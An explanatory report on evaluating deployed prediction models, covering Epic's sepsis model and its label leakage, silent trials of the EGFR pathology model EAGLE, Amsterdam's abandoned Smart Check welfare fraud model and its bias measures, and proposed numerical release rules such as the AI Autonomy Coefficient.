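Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it properly. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic rebuilt the model, and the new version is much better at picking out patients at risk, though most of its alerts are still false.

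### How the model spread

Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis warning system, because early treatment saves lives and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. Epic's model came with its medical records software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were Epic customers.

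Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model applies a fixed weight to each piece of data from the patient's record and combines the weighted data into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC (the AUROC from the first section) between 0.76 and 0.83. Many hospitals relied on that sheet in place of a gate, because hospitals commonly switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients.

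Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. They examined the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. To decide who had developed sepsis, they used federal surveillance criteria, or diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure. With an alert threshold of 6, the published figures give these four boxes:

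| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight alerts was correct. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Clinicians had already given antibiotics in time to most of the patients the model caught. The model flagged 183 septic patients who did not get antibiotics within three hours of onset. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed were treated in time, which leaves about 680 whom clinicians also missed or caught late. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients who most needed a warning.

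### Why a different threshold could not repair it

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It told Jercich that a higher threshold would spare doctors and nurses some false alarms, and that each health system has to set thresholds for its own users. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

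The threshold was an ordinary choice. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Michigan Medicine's operations committee had picked 6 for the hospital's own alerts and that Epic recommended between 5 and 8. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each one.

Epic was right that different users need different thresholds, but a threshold only determines how far down the ranked list of patients the alerts go. It doesn't change the ranking, which the AUC measures. This table is calculated for 1,000 patients, 70 of whom will develop sepsis, assuming that the scores of the septic and the other patients follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The first three rows are for a model with an AUC of 0.63, and the second is close to Michigan's real results. The last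 row is for a model with an AUC of 0.90.

| AUC and threshold | Alerts | Cases caught, out of 70 | False alarms | Alerts per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63, high threshold | 55 | 8 | 47 | 7 |
| 0.63, middle threshold | 180 | 22 | 158 | 8 |
| 0.63, low threshold | 656 | 56 | 600 | 12 |
| 0.90, same number of alerts as the middle threshold | 180 | 53 | 127 | 3 |

Raising the threshold, as Epic suggested, removes most of the false alarms but leaves 62 of the 70 septic patients without a warning. Lowering it far enough to catch 80% of cases triggers alerts for two-thirds of the hospital's patients. The better model catches more than twice as many cases as Epic's does at the middle threshold, with the same number of alerts, because it ranks more of the septic patients near the top.

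### Inputs that gave away the clinicians' decisions

Epic's and Michigan's AUCs differ partly because they used different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A model trained on that definition learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise and when.

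The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 12:15 the model takes in the new data and its score rises above the threshold. At 12:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 12:55 credits the model with a warning 40 minutes early, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis since noon. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain part of the answer.

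Kamran and colleagues measured how much the model's performance depended on such cases. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The team calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

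| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance, so no alert threshold could have helped. Its alerts were right 5% of the time, about the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so staff learned almost nothing from an alert.

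Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because early predictions are harder for any model. The records held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when treatment began, and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop may come from the shortage of early data, and the rest is consistent with leakage. Either way, Epic's model performed poorly early on, when a hospital would want the warning.

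The first model did better at some other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's result, good or bad.

### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version was a rebuild, with a different target, type of model and inputs, although the company described it as a normal improvement to its software.

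The new target is Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. It requires a suspected infection, shown in the record by a culture and antibiotics, plus a rise of at least two points on an organ failure scale. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. That may be true, but the definition was two years old when the model reached hospitals.

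Sepsis-3 is more precise than billing codes but still depends partly on clinicians. A patient with sepsis who never receives a culture and antibiotics does not count as a case, so the new model can't learn from patients everyone missed.

Gradient-boosted trees replaced the single formula. These are small decision trees built in series, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike the formula, the trees can learn that a reading matters only in combination with another. They use 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates.

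It is less clear how thoroughly Epic removed the inputs that reveal treatment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that the redesign addressed earlier concerns about method, and they list the use of antibiotics as an input among the old model's likely weaknesses. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, still include medicines given to the patient among the new model's inputs, without specifying which ones. Only tests on scores calculated before treatment can settle whether the leakage has stopped.

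Hospitals can also tune the new model by training it on their own records. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, used about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.

### How the rebuilt model performed

In the best comparison, Wong and colleagues evaluated both versions of the Epic model on the same 227,091 encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had trained the new version on its own data. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's.

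This comparison slightly favours the new model. Its alerts can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, so an alert can make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The old model's scores were hidden and could not have this effect. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

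Two other health systems did run the new model silently. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals before considering its use. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it at Tufts Medicine's three Boston-area hospitals, without training it on local data, and reported the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

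| Evaluation of the new model | Encounters | AUC per stay | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, live | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, silent | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The good result at Tufts suggests that much of the improvement came from the redesign rather than from local training. Local testing is still necessary, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

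The leakage has mostly gone too. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the clinicians' first order, the AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the team counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, although Dutta and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss. That drop deserves more attention, because lactate was the first order in 47% of the hospitalisations that Kamran and colleagues examined.

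These AUCs also overstate how useful the model would be to a nurse. Of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The model's AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance to 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports.

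When the model is evaluated once per stay, it counts as having detected sepsis if any score crosses the threshold in time. But half of the patients at Michigan received at least 93 scores, and staff have to handle alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues used a similar method and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, so the lower AUC at Tufts may partly reflect the missing local training or the way the team averaged its results. But Wong and colleagues also found that staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

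The two teams disagree about the remedy. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a set period after the first, such as eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, which then silences the later, useful one. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the model with silencing on.

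Rebuilding the model clearly improved how well it ranked patients by risk. Nobody has shown that the new model saves lives, and the four-system study was not designed to test this. Many patients are also still scored by the old model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original, three years after Epic had replaced it.

### What a month of silence would have shown

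Michigan Medicine saw about 240 cases of sepsis a month during the 2021 study. With that many, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.67. A one-month silent trial could therefore have ruled out the lowest AUC on Epic's information sheet, 0.76, before any nurse received an alert. The hospital would have needed its own definition of sepsis, but no extra tests or appointments.

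A live test on current patients also exposes practical problems. Epic advises against relying on the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them. At Emory, 10% did. The difference depends on how quickly each hospital draws blood and runs the test, which the developer can't know in advance.

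### EAGLE and a reference that does not depend on opinion

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so the result of a silent trial depends on how sepsis is defined. EAGLE, a model for lung cancer, had a firmer reference. It examines an ordinary microscope slide of a tumour and predicts whether the cancer has a mutation in the *EGFR* gene. Patients with the mutation should receive drugs that target it, so doctors usually wait for the result before starting treatment.

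Full genetic sequencing gives that answer in two to three weeks. A rapid test is quicker, but it uses up tissue, and in up to a quarter of cases too little is left for sequencing. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, wanted to use EAGLE to avoid some of the rapid tests. They scored both EAGLE and the rapid test against the sequencing results, without using pathologists' opinions or treatment decisions.

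The work went through several of the stages in the first section:

- The team trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. On 1,742 other slides from the same hospital its AUC was 0.847, and on 1,484 slides from elsewhere it was 0.870.
- EAGLE did much better on samples from the original tumour (0.90) than on samples from places to which the cancer had spread (0.75), so the team proposed it only for the former.
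- On a further set of cases, which included 374 samples from original tumours, the team chose the thresholds.
- EAGLE then ran silently on new cases as they arrived, and its AUC was 0.890.

The AUC was 0.896 for original tumours at the thresholds stage, and it hardly changed when the model went into live use. The AUC of the kidney model in the first section fell from 0.90 to 0.50 at the same point.

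EAGLE has two thresholds. The laboratory would treat samples below the lower one as negative and samples above the upper one as positive, and would run the rapid test only on those in between. Campanella and colleagues looked for thresholds at which EAGLE and the rapid test together would be about as reliable as the rapid test alone, which found 92% of mutations. The most cautious pair of thresholds would have avoided 25% of rapid tests and the least cautious 43%. These figures are calculated, because the laboratory still carries out every test in a silent trial.

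A silent trial at one hospital is also weak evidence of how a model will perform on other patients. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, tested EAGLE on 2,098 patients, most from Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and the rest from Europe. The AUC was 0.83 at Dana-Farber and 0.81 in Europe, but only 0.68 among Dana-Farber's Asian patients. That group was small, so the interval is wide (0.55 to 0.78). The result is still a serious warning, because 63% of those patients had an EGFR mutation, compared with 25% of all the Dana-Farber patients.

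Rakaee and colleagues also tried thresholds that would have avoided 57% of rapid tests. With these thresholds, the combined process found 84% of mutations. They call this high sensitivity, but the rapid test alone found 92% in New York. The patients differed, so EAGLE may not account for the whole gap. A hospital should still investigate the gap before it gives up more than half of its rapid tests.

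### Running silent trials routinely

Silent trials are laborious because someone has to find each eligible case, fetch the data, run the model and match its output with the later result. Several of EAGLE's developers built *STEP* to automate this work for pathology and have used it to test EAGLE at three institutions in New York and Munich.

*STEP* searches the laboratory's records on a schedule and sends each new slide to the model. It labels each job with the slide and model version, so repeated searches do not process a slide twice and results from different versions stay separate. When a job fails, *STEP* records the failure and staff can retry the job. Later information, such as a sequencing result, goes into the same record.

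With such a log, a hospital can report what share of eligible cases the model scored and how long each result took. A model could have an excellent AUC on the slides it processes and still be of little use if one slide in five never reaches it. *STEP*'s developers have so far shown that the software works at three sites with different computer systems. They have not published EAGLE's accuracy at each site, and they acknowledge that the software itself cannot establish whether a model is safe or effective.

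Silent trials remain rare. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* started from 891 articles and found 75 that qualified, from 16 countries. According to *STEP*'s developers, EAGLE's was the only one that tested a model on ordinary stained pathology slides. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the review team is now part of an effort to write guidance, and that the effort's leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory. The Epic case supports requiring them for any model that hundreds of hospitals will switch on, since a month's delay does little harm.

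### What clinicians do with the alerts

The review also found relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the AI, which a silent trial can't show. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of encounters, and nurses would have had to check about nine flagged encounters for each case of sepsis. The model's AUC would be 0.89 whether nurses checked all nine or started dismissing the alerts after a week, as some of Penda's clinicians in Nairobi did with theirs.

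Evidence on whether the alerts improve care is limited and mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the original Epic model did not speed up antibiotics for patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite one by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the model. Cull's study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even without any lives being saved.

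False alerts can also do harm, because staff who investigate them have less time for other patients and some patients will receive antibiotics they don't need. A hospital whose silent trial has gone well could measure the alerts' effects by copying Penda's comparison group and hiding the alerts on a randomly chosen half of its wards. It could then compare how soon septic patients got antibiotics, how many other patients received them unnecessarily, and how many patients died.

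## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, corrected and then abandoned

The city of Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before using it, whereas many hospitals switched on Epic's sepsis model without testing it on their own patients. On nearly a year of past applications, Smart Check wrongly flagged too many people with foreign nationalities, so the city corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals instead, and the city had no clear evidence that it chose better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it that November, although some of the team wanted another year.

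Officials knew that such a project could go badly wrong. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that produced risk profiles, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and later opened it to outsiders, which is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found few independent evaluations of systems governments actually use.

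The outsiders were journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in June 2025. The main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures, but the test results largely matched the city's internal reports.

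### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may have to wait for money they need during the investigation. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

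The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year. Because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money, it also expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

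Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

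No one could be denied benefits on the basis of a flag alone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled as worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training set included only people the city had chosen to investigate, so it was a poor sample of ordinary applicants.

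The labels also depended on investigators' judgement, and the city admitted the labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce past biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly predict more fraud in that group.

### Counting wrongful flags

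The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group who are flagged despite having nothing wrong with their applications, divided by the group's size. In a hypothetical month, 200 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people apply. The model flags 40 of the Dutch applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 of the non-Dutch applicants, 15 of them wrongly. The false positive share is 20/200, or 10%, for the Dutch group and 15/100, or 15%, for the non-Dutch group. A non-Dutch applicant is therefore 1.5 times as likely to face an unnecessary investigation.

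Yet half of the flags in each group are wrong, so the model would be fair by a measure that compared only how reliable the flags were. Amsterdam rejected that measure because it considered a wrongful investigation a harm and wanted to spread the harm evenly. The city's own measure is also practical, since staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model:

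| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to find | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. They differ because investigators considered more of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. The percentages imply about 60%, compared with 47% of the Dutch cases. The city's measure therefore understates the disparity among applicants whose papers were in order. Non-Dutch applicants in that group were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones, but the ratio is only 1.3 by the city's measure because a smaller share of all non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

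When groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, an imperfect model can't equalise all of these error rates at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this result when it argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Amsterdam still had to choose which gap mattered most, which was as much a political choice as a technical one.

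### The first bias and its correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

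The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals. This gave the city a human baseline for fairness, which Utah lacked when it began testing AI prescription renewals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Imagine 100 past cases involving people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 involving people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50 cases worth investigating. The remaining cases get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, so each group also has about 50 cases not worth investigating.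 Nationality then no longer predicts whether a case in the weighted data was worth investigating, so the model is less likely to use other inputs as a stand-in for it. The city raised and lowered the weights for the same groups of cases as in this example.

The correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction only tuned the model. It left the investigators' labels unchanged, and the city did not try to correct the other biases. The gap in the flags' reliability grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity, which the city had not checked for, also grew.

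Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that equal results for two large groups could hide unfair treatment of smaller ones, such as women with a migration background.

Amsterdam had chosen the correction after seeing how the first model went wrong, so it needed to test the new version on later applications. It went straight to a live pilot instead of first running a second silent trial, like the one for the repaired kidney model. Such a trial would have taken a few months and, like the city's test of the first version, would not have affected applicants.

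### Objections from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, but it remained unpersuaded after two further meetings. In March 2022, two months before the city found bias in the first model, the council advised stopping the project.

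The council objected to inputs such as age, and to using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also considered the model disproportionate, because the city would have to process every applicant's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group.

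Removing inputs addressed only the first objection. No improvement to the model could have addressed the objection about proportion, because fraud would still be rare and the city would still score everyone. Officials could have replied that caseworkers already read every application, so a score added little intrusion. The council could reasonably have answered that a hidden pattern in 15 pieces of data is harder to contest than a caseworker's question about a missing bank statement.

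Like Utah's medical board, the Participation Council could advise but had no veto. A good argument for this is that elected politicians should decide public policy. But Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The pilot began with the approval of officials, data protection bodies and a paid consultant, but without the consent of either council.

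The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* say that the city should make clear from the start what it will do with people's input, and that some decisions will go against that input. Promising people a remedy afterwards may not make up for overruling them. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly, and benefit recipients still rejected the AI.

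### What happened in the pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It ran from April to August 2023 according to the City of Amsterdam's project summary, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The model flagged more applicants than the old process, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The journalists also found that applicants with children were at greater risk.

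Accounts conflict on whether the model outperformed caseworkers. The journalists found that it was no better at picking out applications that needed investigating. The city's summary describes an evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives and an inconclusive result on bias. The accounts also differ on whether there was a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application that the model scored, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with. The human review may have been the enforcement department's check on flagged applications. The claim that the model did better has little support without a fair comparison, which would have needed caseworkers to screen all 1,600 applications without seeing the scores.

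The training data probably explains the excess of flags. If about half of the training cases needed investigating and the scores were accurate for those cases, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case needed investigating, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applicants needed investigating, the same score would mean odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports therefore considers the threshold too low and easy to fix. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but, as with Epic's model, would not have improved the ranking of applicants.

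The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have overcorrected for nationality, but it did not target gender, and the gender gap also reversed. Chance could be part of the reason. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's risk of being wrongly flagged would be 22% higher, with a 95% interval from 7% lower to 62% higher.

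The investigators' judgements may also have affected the result. A flag counts as wrong only if they find nothing that needed investigating. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those applicants would have counted as wrongly flagged, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch applicants. On the city's measure, this would look the same as real unfairness in the model.

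### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. De Zwart had formally recommended this earlier in the month, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. The council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and supported the alderman's decision on 17 April.

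The city's goals for the pilot were better detection, fewer false positives, less bias and decisions that people could understand. It had also made preventing unintended discrimination a condition, and the team knew it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias. But the city's published summaries contain no numerical targets or limits for any of this, such as the largest acceptable gap between men and women. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not meet the condition "with certainty". No pilot can provide certainty, so the condition as worded would have ruled out both caseworkers and any model.

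His reasons were also political. He later told the council that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Cost seems to have mattered less. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, far less than the savings it had forecast for one year.

### The case for another correction

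De Koning and others on the team did not think the results necessarily justified scrapping Smart Check. They wanted perhaps 12 months to test and refine it. More data would have helped. With the error rates in the example above, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between women and men. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken 12 to 20 months, depending on which dates are right.

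However, more testing would only have measured the bias more precisely. The team could have tried to remove it by reweighting the data again, but the first weights had failed to carry over to live applications, and the new ones would have been fitted to a small pilot. The labels would still have come from the same investigations.

Better labels would have required rebuilding the training set from randomly chosen applications, which experts could review without consequences for the applicants. This would have been slow because few applications need investigating. The old training set had at least 1,700 cases worth investigating. If 7% of applicants are worth investigating, the city would have had to review about 24,000 applications to find as many, and at the pilot's pace those would have taken four to six years to arrive. A smaller set might have been enough, but the model would have been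 less reliable.

Groot Wassink was therefore right to stop the pilot. It exposed more people to investigation without good evidence of a benefit, and the obvious fix had already failed once. Uncertainty about the bias would have justified a longer test if the model had clearly helped, or if the test had carried no consequences for applicants. If the city had still wanted to prevent debts, it could have changed the system's role, for example by having software point out missing or contradictory information to applicants before they submitted the form.

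Some critics would reject any version that scores applicants for investigation. De Zwart considers it illegitimate to use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do, and suggested that the city look instead for residents who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias. That argument is weaker on its own, because the city found bias in its caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated but still opposed the model. Test results could not settle her objection or de Zwart's, because both are about what a government may do to people who depend on it.

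Others draw narrower conclusions. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow welfare recipients to be profiled under strict conditions, without using characteristics such as gender. A month before the cancellation, the City of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, and gave checking parking payments as an example of a useful application. Bodaar now rules out AI for evaluating welfare applicants and thinks it was perhaps unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems.

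Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to a process with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter, the city listed its safeguards, including optional training and a second employee's check of every decision. The second employee can catch a mistake in one file but can't see that the department wrongly investigates more women than men. The city already has a way to measure that by counting wrongful flags, and it could apply it to its caseworkers every year.

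## Published rules for approving, limiting or re-engineering a system

Amsterdam had published no numerical limit on bias when Smart Check's pilot ended, so officials had to decide afterwards how much bias was acceptable. Three recent research proposals set out the whole decision in advance, including the calculations. Under the AI Autonomy Coefficient, a system goes back to its engineers if it disagrees with people too often. READY finds the least human review needed to make a system reliable enough. A third method uses experts' ratings to decide which AI answers can go out unchecked. The Australian government requires its agencies to release AI in phases, but its release criteria contain no numbers.

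### The AI Autonomy Coefficient

Some products sold as AI depend on hidden workers who do most of the job. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a test to expose them. The coefficient is the share of decisions that the AI makes without a person stepping in. A company sets a target, such as 0.8, and follows these steps:

1. Train the model and run it on a reserved test set. Calculate the share of decisions in which its confidence exceeds a chosen level.
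2. If that share reaches the target, run the model in shadow mode while a person decides the same tasks without seeing its answers.
3. Label every task on which the two disagree "Human-Required", and calculate the share of tasks that remain.
4. If that share also reaches the target, release the system and keep monitoring the coefficient.

A system that misses the target at either stage goes back to step 1. If a product marketed as AI scores below 0.5, the paper treats it as disguised human labour.

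The evidence is one case study, in which a product already on the market scored 0.38 and its successor first scored 0.45, then passed with 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. Mairittha and colleagues don't report how many tasks they used or how often either system was right. The 0.38 is the share of live decisions made without a person, while the 0.85 measures agreement with people in shadow mode.

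Suppose the equipment insurer from the first section runs this test on 1,000 requests and later learns the right decision for each from returns, injuries and appeals.

| Outcome | Requests | How the coefficient counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | AI can do it |
| Both wrong | 30 | AI can do it |
| Only the system right | 130 | Needs a human |
| Only the caseworker right | 90 | Needs a human |

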